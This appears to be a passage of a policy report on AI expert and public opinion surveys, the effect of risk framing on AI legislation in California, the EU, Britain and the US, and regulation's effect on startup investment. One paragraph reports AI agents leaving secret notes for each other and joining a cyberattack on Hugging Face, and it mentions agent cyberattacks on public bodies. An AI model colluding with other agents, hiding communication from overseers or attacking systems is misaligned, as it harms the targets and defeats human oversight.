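Field also asked the experts about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is too low.) No respondent was that unfamiliar with machine learning algorithms. So an expert in building AI can know little about the theory of how it might go wrong.

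People who knew the safety concepts better were more worried. Of respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read it, and someone who has read it and rejected it would count as familiar. The relationship is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also had respondents read short passages about AI, mostly warnings, which changed their views very little.

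Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey also showed how unreliable such forecasts can be. One group of researchers was asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Another group was asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the wording alone seems to have moved the forecast by nearly 70 years.

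In a survey published in 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts in the United States whether they trusted American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. About 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company employees know more about what their employers do internally, but they also have more reason to think well of them.

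All these surveys compare opinions with other opinions. A better test is to compare forecasts with what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from AI specialists and from superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events who mostly do not work in AI. The specialists gave about a 9% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave about 2%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated the chance, though the specialists were closer.

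Across all the tournament's subjects, which included disease, nuclear weapons and climate, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between specialists and superforecasters on the questions settled by then. Accuracy on those questions also did not predict how worried someone was about human extinction. Not all the AI specialists built AI, and results from a few years of short-term questions are weak evidence about rare disasters. Still, on questions that could be checked, knowing AI seems to have helped people predict what AI could do, but the results do not show who was right about the greatest dangers.

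### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to the public (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. One set of questions asked when AI would be able to match a skilled expert at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

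| Measure | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (people with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 (people with jobs) | 5% | over half |
| Say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |

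Anthropic's staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI could already do, but the staff expected it to improve much faster. This doesn't fit one argument for the objection, that experience teaches builders which impressive claims to discount. If that were so, the staff should have expected less progress than the public did.

They are not typical builders, though. Park (2026) notes in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, that the staff came from every department, so some do not develop AI. They had also chosen to work for a company whose leaders say that AI will soon transform the world, and many probably own shares in it. Staff at a company that makes less ambitious products might have answered quite differently.

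Anthropic's survey methods also affect the comparison between staff and the public. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Including them would have lowered the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The public sample also came from an online panel that people join voluntarily, so it excluded adults who do not use the internet.

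When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the questions again in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%, a small move towards the staff's view in about a month. That does not prove the staff right, but if AI keeps improving quickly and the public keeps moving in the same direction, it will start to look as though Anthropic's employees saw AI's progress coming sooner than the public did.

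### What AI can do and what it does to people

In both groups surveyed, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff expected AI to become more capable than everyone else did, but the researchers concluded that the two groups probably did not have different theories of the labour market.

One would expect this if building AI teaches people about AI but not about economics. Whether accountants lose their jobs depends on whether a model can do their work, but also on what clients want, what the law requires and what new work appears. Computer scientists have no special training in the last three.

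Geoffrey Hinton knew much more about neural networks than about hospitals when he made a famous mistake in 2016. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work that made modern AI possible, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or possibly ten. AI did become very good at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also examine patients, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for decisions. A decade later, several countries still had too few of them.

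Builders' optimism about AI's effect on society therefore deserves less deference than their forecasts about the technology. In the Pew surveys, 56% of the AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The public worried that AI would weaken basic human abilities and that nobody could control it. The experts could reasonably correct a mistaken belief about how a model works, but a teacher may know more than an engineer about whether teenagers will learn to write if a chatbot does it for them.

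Public views were also more complicated than the word "fear" suggests. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported that respondents to an Anthropic survey of nearly 11,000 people expected both real productivity gains and some pain for workers in jobs exposed to AI.

Some public bodies collect information that no AI company has. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of AISI's simulated network, receives reports from organisations that have suffered cyberattacks. It is better placed than OpenAI to know which hospitals and companies have weak defences and how long they take to recover, although OpenAI knows more about how its models break into a network.

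## Does stressing risk or opportunity change policy?

Critics and defenders of official warnings tend to assume that what leaders say about AI affects what their governments do. A minister who hears about AI's dangers for a year might back a rule that they would have rejected after a year of hearing about growth. But ministers might also decide for other reasons, such as an election result, a donor's wishes or a cyberattack, and then choose language to suit the decision.

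If framing changes decisions, officials who happen to receive different messages should decide differently, and new language should appear before new policy. If framing only justifies decisions made for other reasons, people will use the same language to defend opposite policies, and officials will change policy in response to events even when the language stays the same.

On 11 February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law to help people harmed by AI sue for damages, saying that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. JD Vance argued for opportunity over caution in Paris the same day, but the Commission must have drafted its plans earlier, so the shared date is not evidence that his speech caused the withdrawal.

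Framing might also determine whether officials look at a subject at all. Most experiments have measured this attention, because it is much easier to observe than a decision.

### Experiments on legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the closest test. In late 2021, two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Each email contained a story, expert information or, as a control, basic background on the think tank, and stressed either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI. The researchers randomly assigned each office one of these six versions, so differences in the responses should come from the emails and not from the kind of legislator who received them.

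*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes two of the stories. One was about growing competition between the United States and China. The other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked through to a story or fact sheet, registered for a webinar on AI policy or attended it.

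Compared with the control, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. The researchers treated the two as equally effective. They also found that legislators engaged as much with the ethical frame as with the economic one, regardless of party.

These percentages are relative, so their practical importance depends on how many offices responded to the control. If 5% did, to use an invented figure, a 34% increase would bring the rate to 6.7%. With about 2,400 offices in each of the three groups, roughly 40 more offices would have responded to the stories than to the control.

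The result on frames, which is the most relevant to official warnings, suggests that stressing ethical harm gets no more attention than stressing competition. But the two frames only roughly match risk and opportunity, since a story about China overtaking America is also a warning. The control emails also had a frame, so the experiment can't show whether either frame works better than none.

There are also many steps between clicking a link and passing a law. The person who clicks may be an assistant. The legislator then has to form a view, somebody has to write a bill, and the bill has to get through committees, votes in (usually) two chambers and a possible veto by the governor. A click doesn't show which way a legislator leans, because someone who reads about Williams may want to ban facial recognition or to defend the police. The experiment also predates ChatGPT. Legislators in states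 that had not yet passed AI laws engaged more, so such messages may matter less now that most politicians have opinions about AI.

Similar trials on other subjects have had mixed results. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use, each with about 6,000 to 11,000 emails. But the recipients had already championed the subject, so they were a receptive audience. In four trials on climate change, a plain message got more clicks than versions with emotional language, striking numbers or appeals to what others were doing. A study of messages about childcare found that stories could reduce legislators' support.

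Pereira, Perez and colleagues (2026) sent local politicians in six Western countries different invitations to a webinar on climate solutions. They argue that one reason politicians don't learn about new policies is that they doubt the source's credibility. If so, the objection that officials do not build AI could limit a warning's influence on other politicians, even where the objection is a poor guide to whether the warning is true.

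Abendroth-Dias's *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?* came closer to measuring opinions about rules. The experiment randomly assigned 1,310 people in the EU and the United States to read about disinformation, job losses or online child safety. Reading about disinformation or child safety changed conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than those of liberals, who already supported it more. So the choice of which danger to stress may matter as much as the choice to stress danger. But the sample mixed policymakers and lobbyists with the general public, and no group read about AI's benefits.

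The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center about an experiment inside a southern state legislature. Zelizer met about 75 legislators and briefed them on a random selection from 16 real bills, which made them more likely to support the bills they were briefed on. This is good evidence that information can change a politician's position, but the bills were not about frontier AI, and a private meeting gives a legislator more information than a speech does.

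Officials' views can also change outside experiments. In *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. Between the two surveys, support for regulating AI rose to a majority among Republican officials. ChatGPT came out during that year, so they may have been reacting to the technology, the coverage of it, or both.

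Framing may have more influence over which politicians get involved. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff study state AI laws from 2019 to 2022 and describe a tactic they call subsystem shopping. Because AI touches many subjects, a bill's supporters can choose which one to attach it to. They might present a rule on algorithms as a matter of insurance pricing, which few voters feel strongly about, rather than as part of a national argument over race or policing. The bill then goes to different people, who may be more willing to compromise. The evidence comes from case studies and a survey that only about 2% of legislators answered, but framing could plausibly affect a law in this way without changing anyone's mind.

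### Decisions from 2023 to 2026

No government chooses its speeches at random, so the remaining evidence comes from comparing decisions and asking what else had changed.

| Date | Decision | Main argument | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Safety and security | Revoked in January 2025 |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | The danger is real but the bill is badly aimed | No law |
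| January 2025 | President Trump's first AI order of his second term | American leadership | In force; replaced Biden's approach |
| February 2025 | Britain renames AISI | Security and growth | No new powers |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Innovation, trust and safety | In force |
| November 2025 | European Commission proposes delaying AI Act duties | Simpler rules and competitiveness | Main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 |
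| December 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | One national standard | Congress has not overridden state laws |
| September to November 2026 | Burnham's warnings | Loss of control | No AI bill |

### California's veto and its later law

California offers the best comparison because the same governor considered two bills by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, a year apart. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. An Assembly committee analysis called the bill a strong framework for oversight, given the danger of losing control of autonomous AI.

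In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and did not account for whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office titled its statement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) and included a section on "California's AI dominance". Both this statement and the veto message said that the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

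Newsom warned of catastrophe when he vetoed a strict bill, then signed a milder one, SB 53, while celebrating the industry. If stressing risk reliably produced rules, we would expect the opposite. His stated reason for the veto, that the bill would miss small but dangerous models, doesn't explain the difference well, since SB 53 also applies only to models above a computing threshold. He could reply that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light.

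SB 53's duties are lighter than those in SB 1047. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which a California Assembly analysis describes as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, according to another Assembly analysis. Wiener's press release, published by the California Senate, presented SB 53 as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law.

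Lobbying probably explains much of the change. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Eight members of Congress from California also intervened. In 2025 CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* listed OpenAI and business groups among the opponents of SB 53, but Anthropic backed it and the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. For example, the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer rose from $100 million in one version to $500 million in the final law.

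OpenAI still opposed the bill, though, so lobbying doesn't explain why Newsom signed one at all. Three other things had changed by then. A group of experts he had appointed after the veto had recommended more transparency. Developers' own reports had shown what Wiener, in a release, called "concerning capability jumps". And the federal government had abandoned its previous rules, leaving a gap that the governor's office said SB 53 would fill.

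SB 53 also partly reflects the argument that builders know more than officials. Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the law leaves companies, "which hold much of the relevant technical expertise", to design their own precautions, while officials check what they claim. This may be why it attracted support from people usually wary of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" and reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws.

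The first big test of SB 53 went badly. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a message board where agents had been leaving secret notes, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. A state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law, according to Mission Local. Most of the law's definitions of a reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thought Newsom should have signed the original bill.

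Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California legislators introduced further bills in December 2026, including some on recursive self-improvement and independent oversight of developers. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide on any that pass. The incident seems to have done more than any speech to put these ideas back on the agenda, although builders' warnings in September may have helped.

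### Europe delays its AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Companies were due to comply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European executives asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In November the Commission proposed one. The European Parliament and the member states then agreed on fixed dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

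The Commission described this as simplification and an aid to competitiveness, which fits the case Emmanuel Macron had been making since 2023. There was also a practical reason, as European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that set out how companies can comply. Someone very worried about AI might accept a delay on those grounds.

But the standards were already behind schedule in July, when the Commission ruled out a pause, so something else probably changed its mind. Industry pressure had grown. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, and in September Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Trump's threat and Draghi's argument pushed in the same direction, so their effects are hard to separate.

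The delay also left in place the Act's duties on general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. These duties are the closest to what officials warn about when they discuss frontier AI. Talk of opportunity in Europe therefore coincided with weaker rules on hiring and lending, but much less change in the rules on the most capable models.

### Britain changes its language twice

British governments have shifted their emphasis both toward risk and toward opportunity since 2024 without passing a law on frontier AI. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. By January 2025, Keir Starmer's government was promoting an AI Opportunities Action Plan, and a month later, like the United States, it declined to sign the Paris summit declaration.

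Days after the summit, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work "won't change". The institute kept adding technical staff, so talk of growth did not stop the government from investing in people who look for dangers. But its agenda did narrow, and people harmed by biased systems are the most likely to lose out.

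The government, meanwhile, kept delaying the promised bill. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding it back to stay in line with the Trump administration. They had other reasons to wait, including a bitter dispute with musicians and writers over whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work. Economic growth was also weak, which gave the government a reason to avoid annoying American investors.

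In autumn 2026 the prime minister, Burnham, shifted his emphasis to the danger of AI, which makes a useful test of whether stressing risk changes policy. At the Labour conference he promised to seek a new global code on AI. But his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and partly because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

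Lawyers disagreed. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position" because developers can train on material they own or have licensed. Developers who use other people's work without permission usually risk a lawsuit rather than prosecution. The restriction on unlicensed training also does not protect the British public from models trained abroad. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that this had happened in Britain.

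Events seem to explain Burnham's new language better than any campaign to reframe AI does. He had shown little interest in the subject before taking office in July. Then Hugging Face was attacked, Jacob Coxon resigned, and reports emerged that AI agents had conducted cyberattacks on public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. MPs added to the pressure by summoning four leading developers to a hearing in October on whether testing before release should be compulsory, Koopman reported.

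Campaigners did influence what some politicians said. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how the group, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, met parliamentarians repeatedly until more of them spoke openly about the threat. The account is plausible, even though the politicians who accept such meetings may already be inclined to agree and a campaign group has an incentive to describe its work as a success.

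By early December neither the campaign nor Burnham's speeches had produced an AI bill. His four principles were not binding, and AISI still relied on companies' cooperation. This doesn't prove the warnings failed, since a law usually takes more than a few months and Burnham wanted an international agreement first. A better test is whether he introduces a bill by the end of 2027, when the G20 presidency will no longer be a reason to wait.

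### Washington and the states

American officials talked about the risks of AI well before they had rules to address them. Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, found that discussions of AI policy paid a lot of attention to social and ethical questions, but that officials' consideration of them was "partially superficial" and tended to be absorbed into concern about innovation and geopolitical competition.

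Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further. It used a law written for national emergencies to require companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and replaced it within the week with one about American leadership in AI.

Here the language and the policy changed together, but they changed under a new president with different advisers, donors and voters. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier. The election therefore explains both changes, even if Trump's talk of opportunity persuaded no one. The case mainly shows that a rule is easy to undo when only a president's signature supports it.

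Competition with China can't by itself explain why a president restricts AI or loosens the rules on it, because presidents have used it to defend both. Biden cited it when restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Trump cited it when removing rules on American developers, yet in December 2025 he allowed Nvidia to sell China one of its more powerful chips.

New capabilities influenced Trump's government, at least briefly, even though he kept describing AI as an opportunity. Mythos prompted officials to consider the 90-day review that Trump later weakened. In September he called the danger a hoax while his Treasury Secretary was discussing rogue AI agents with China. The president's language that year was a poor basis for predicting American policy.

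The administration also failed to turn its language into a law overriding the states. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not overridden those laws.

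Supporters of an override say companies cannot cope with a "patchwork" of state rules. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, reviewed the state laws and concluded that they were not the dire patchwork the administration claimed. It preferred a bill by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn that would let states protect children and consumers more strictly than federal law does. This fits Abendroth-Dias's finding that child safety has a particular effect on conservatives, and may help explain why so many Republican senators voted against their own president's agenda.

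The latest attempt is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Newsweek reports would override state and local laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by December 2026, and the next Congress begins on 3 January. If it passed as written, it could block some of California's new proposals. For now, companies that build frontier models in the United States face stricter published duties from a few states than from the federal government.

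### Lobbying and campaign money

Money is the most popular rival explanation for weak rules. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions influence the outcome more than voters do. On this view, AI policy in Washington will favour the industry unless many more people demand otherwise. One precedent is the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on American elections and got a friendlier Congress.

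AI companies and investors have copied this approach. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. But another AI company, Anthropic, gave $20 million in February 2026 to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

These sums show that companies think policy is worth influencing, but not how many votes the money changed, because donors often support politicians who already agree with them. The Senate's 99–1 vote went against what many technology lobbyists wanted, so the industry does not always win. In California, companies were more successful at softening duties than at preventing a law. Jacobson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the states, where agreement on mild measures gave way to disputes over stronger ones as lobbying became better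 coordinated.

Lobbying and framing are also hard to separate, because lobbyists work mainly by making arguments. Legislators hear phrases like "patchwork" and "losing to China" partly because companies pay people to repeat them. A legislator who then votes against a rule might have believed the argument, wanted a donation or already planned to vote that way. To distinguish these, a researcher would need to run something like Zelizer's experiment on a real AI bill and compare legislators' votes with the donations they had received. Some legislators would hear about danger, others about opportunity and a third group about neither.

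## Do warnings and rules reduce startup investment?

Britain had no AI bill by December 2026, but official warnings could still have cost its startups money. A warning makes investors think a new rule is more likely. Because the rule would raise a startup's costs or limit what it can sell, they offer less for a share of the company or invest in one elsewhere.

Suppose a startup would be worth 100 without a rule and 80 with it. If investors think there is a 10% chance of the rule, the startup is worth 98 to them. If a warning persuades them that the chance is 30%, it is worth 94. The warning has then reduced the startup's value by about 4%, even if the government never passes the rule. (These numbers are invented.)

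A venture capitalist who expects most investments to fail and hopes one will return ten times its cost would hardly notice 4%. The 4% matters more to an investor choosing between two similar startups when only one faces the rule.

The fall almost disappears if the startup would be worth 93 under the rule instead of 80, because a 30% chance of losing 7 costs about as much as a 10% chance of losing 20. This could happen if ministers propose a cheaper rule than investors had feared, or if the rule makes customers more confident. A hospital that would never buy an unchecked diagnostic tool might buy one that outside experts have examined. If the extra sales made the startup worth more than 100 under the rule, a warning that made the rule more likely would raise the startup's price.

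Burnham's warnings probably raised the perceived chance of a British rule by less than 20 percentage points, since his government was in no hurry to legislate. Some investors may even have found the warnings encouraging, because a technology improving fast enough to alarm a prime minister may soon be very profitable.

No study seems to have traced every step from an official's speech to a startup's funding. Researchers have measured some of the steps, mostly what investors do after a law passes.

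### Venture deals after the GDPR

The best-studied law is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman estimated its effect on venture deals using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. If European deals fell from 100 a month to 90 while American deals rose from 100 to 120, the method would attribute a 25% fall to the law, because it assumes that European deals would otherwise also have risen to 120. The estimate is unreliable if that assumption is wrong.

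*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), the first version of the study, used about 21,700 deals from July 2017 to September 2018. It estimated that GDPR reduced the number of weekly deals in the EU by 17.6% and the average deal size by 39.6%. But the data covered only four months after enforcement began.

The published version covers January 2014 to April 2019 and adds a second database. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, gives the main estimate as 26.1% fewer monthly deals in the EU relative to the United States. The fall was about 31% for startups that relied more on data, as one would expect from a data protection law, and 34% for early-stage deals. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American boom is unlikely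 to explain the whole gap. Wagman had financial support from Data Catalyst, a technology policy group, but other researchers can check the results because the deals come from commercial databases.

The timing of the fall in investment is better evidence about the effect of warnings than its size. Investors had two years' notice of the law, yet *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found "considerably lesser effects" between its adoption and its enforcement than afterwards. Deals for consumer-facing startups fell during those two years, while deals for startups that sell to businesses fell only once regulators could enforce the law. In the 2018 version, the economists suggested that the real costs became clear late, when companies such as Google and Apple revealed how they would apply the law to the many startups that depend on their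 platforms.

If investors responded in proportion to the chance of a similar law, a speech that raised that chance by 20 percentage points would reduce deals by about 5%. The two-year delay suggests the true figure is lower, because most of these investors did not react strongly even to a law that had already passed. But the consumer-facing startups show that some investors act early when they are fairly sure who will bear the cost.

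People who retell this research sometimes overstate it. *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, reports that venture investment in European technology companies has fallen by 26% relative to the United States since the GDPR passed. But the economists' 26% was a fall in the number of deals, not in the money invested, and it covered less than a year of enforcement. Both figures are relative to America, so European investment could have grown throughout. ITIF also cites a gap of $1.21 trillion between American and European venture investment from 2015 to 2024. It accepts that the gap was already substantial before the law, and regulators could not enforce the law for the first three years of that period.

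In a later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) reported that EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21%. Deals led by European investors fell by about 13%, but that change was not statistically significant. But deals that combined investors from both sides of the Atlantic became about 37% more likely, mostly because Americans joined as junior partners.

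In a later version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that rely heavily on data with industries that do not, to account for other factors that hurt European startups in general, such as a weak economy. Funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries relative to the others.

This is good evidence that some investors go elsewhere when a law raises costs. It also suggests that distant investors pull back first, probably because they find foreign rules harder to judge. An official warning in London might therefore matter more to a fund in California than to a local one.

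### Did the GDPR kill a third of apps?

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) estimated a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that consumers' total benefit from apps would be about a third lower in the long run.

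That same month, University of Oxford (2022) researchers published a reply objecting that the study had no control group and had overlooked Google's first large-scale removal of outdated apps in the store's ten years. Google's store lost nearly 117,000 apps in one day in March 2018, almost two months before regulators could enforce the law. Apple's store, which had been removing old apps all along, lost about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, not much more than it had lost before. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies but thought they came too early or too late to explain the fall.

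The reply seriously weakens the claim about apps that disappeared. It weakens the claim about new apps less, because deleting old apps does not stop developers from launching new ones, although Google's stricter reviews may have kept some out. Even if both estimates were right, they would measure investment poorly, because many of the missing apps may have been copies of other apps or abandoned projects that no investor had funded.

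### What managers did when they read about regulation

A survey experiment on American managers comes closer to testing the effect of a speech, because the managers only read about regulation. The fullest account is *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), which the same team later published as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024). In August 2019 they surveyed 1,245 managers in healthcare, transport and retail, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. Each manager read one of several short texts, chosen at random, and then said in how many parts of their business they would adopt AI the following year.

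Managers who read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed general law on AI, planned about 16% fewer uses of AI than the control group. Managers who read about rules from their own industry's regulator, such as the FDA for healthcare, also planned slightly fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reminding managers of laws that already applied to AI, such as those on negligence and discrimination, reduced planned uses at least as much as telling them about the proposed law.

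That last result supports the critics' fear that talk alone can put businesses off, since the reminder didn't change the managers' legal position. But the researchers think the managers were unsure how the old laws applied to AI. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* suggests that clearer rules for each industry could encourage companies to adopt AI. If so, a government that warns about AI without making clear what the law requires may harm business more than one that regulates.

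None of the texts significantly reduced the amount that managers planned to spend on AI, but they did change how managers planned to spend it. Managers allocated more of the budget to strategy and less to training staff and buying AI from outside suppliers, which is bad for startups that sell AI to them. Planned uses of AI fell most at firms with revenue below $10 million.

The control group also read about bias, safety and privacy, but its text did not mention the law. The experiment therefore compares reading about risks and regulation with reading about risks alone, and it can't show the effect of a warning about danger by itself. It also measured intentions in 2019, when a manager could put off using AI without worrying much about competitors, which many managers could no longer do in 2026.

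### The AI Act and a law that attracted investors

There is less evidence on the EU's AI Act than on the GDPR. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, compared medical device approvals, new patent filings and venture funding for AI in healthcare over six years, before and after the Act's announcement. They found no lasting, statistically significant change except in data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where average values in the EU differed from those elsewhere. That difference could easily have existed before the announcement. Medical devices are also a special case. Their makers already needed approval to sell them, so the Act added less to their burden than it would to that of a company selling software for screening job applicants.

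A simple before-and-after comparison of investment in European and American AI startups would overstate the AI Act's effect. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. American companies made most of the leading models that followed, so investors had a strong reason to put money into American AI whatever Europe did.

A law can also attract investors. The EU's rules on crypto-assets require exchanges and similar companies to get a licence. The master's thesis *The impact of markets in crypto-assets regulation on venture capital funding* (Soares, 2026) compared European crypto startups subject to the rules with startups in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025. The rules increased quarterly venture funding by 7% to 9%. Funding for late-stage companies grew by 14% to 17%, while early-stage funding did not change significantly.

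This result may not carry over to AI. Crypto had a worse reputation than AI, with famous frauds and collapses in those years, so investors had more to gain from a licence that separated honest companies from fraudulent ones. The result is still a reasonable counterexample to the idea that regulation always drives investors away. The pattern by stage fits what we would expect, because an established company can pay for lawyers more easily than a new startup can.

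### Share prices

Investors in public companies react within minutes, so share prices are one possible measure of a warning's effect. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to track news about four kinds of AI risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and economic or environmental harm. If investors wanted compensation for bearing one of these risks, shares that move with news about it should earn higher returns on average.

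Only the misinformation news passed this test. Buying the shares most sensitive to it and selling the least sensitive would have earned roughly an extra 0.5% a month. But Shen found that most of the stories behind the peaks in this news were about policy, including the progress of the AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen argues that AI policy became clearer at these moments. Companies that invest heavily were especially sensitive to this news, which would make sense if uncertainty about policy makes it hard for them to plan.

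This interpretation came after the results, so it is a hypothesis for others to test. If it is right, uncertainty about the rules may bother investors more than the rules themselves. The study provides little evidence about Burnham's main worry, though, because articles about AI systems failing or escaping control did not produce a usable news series.

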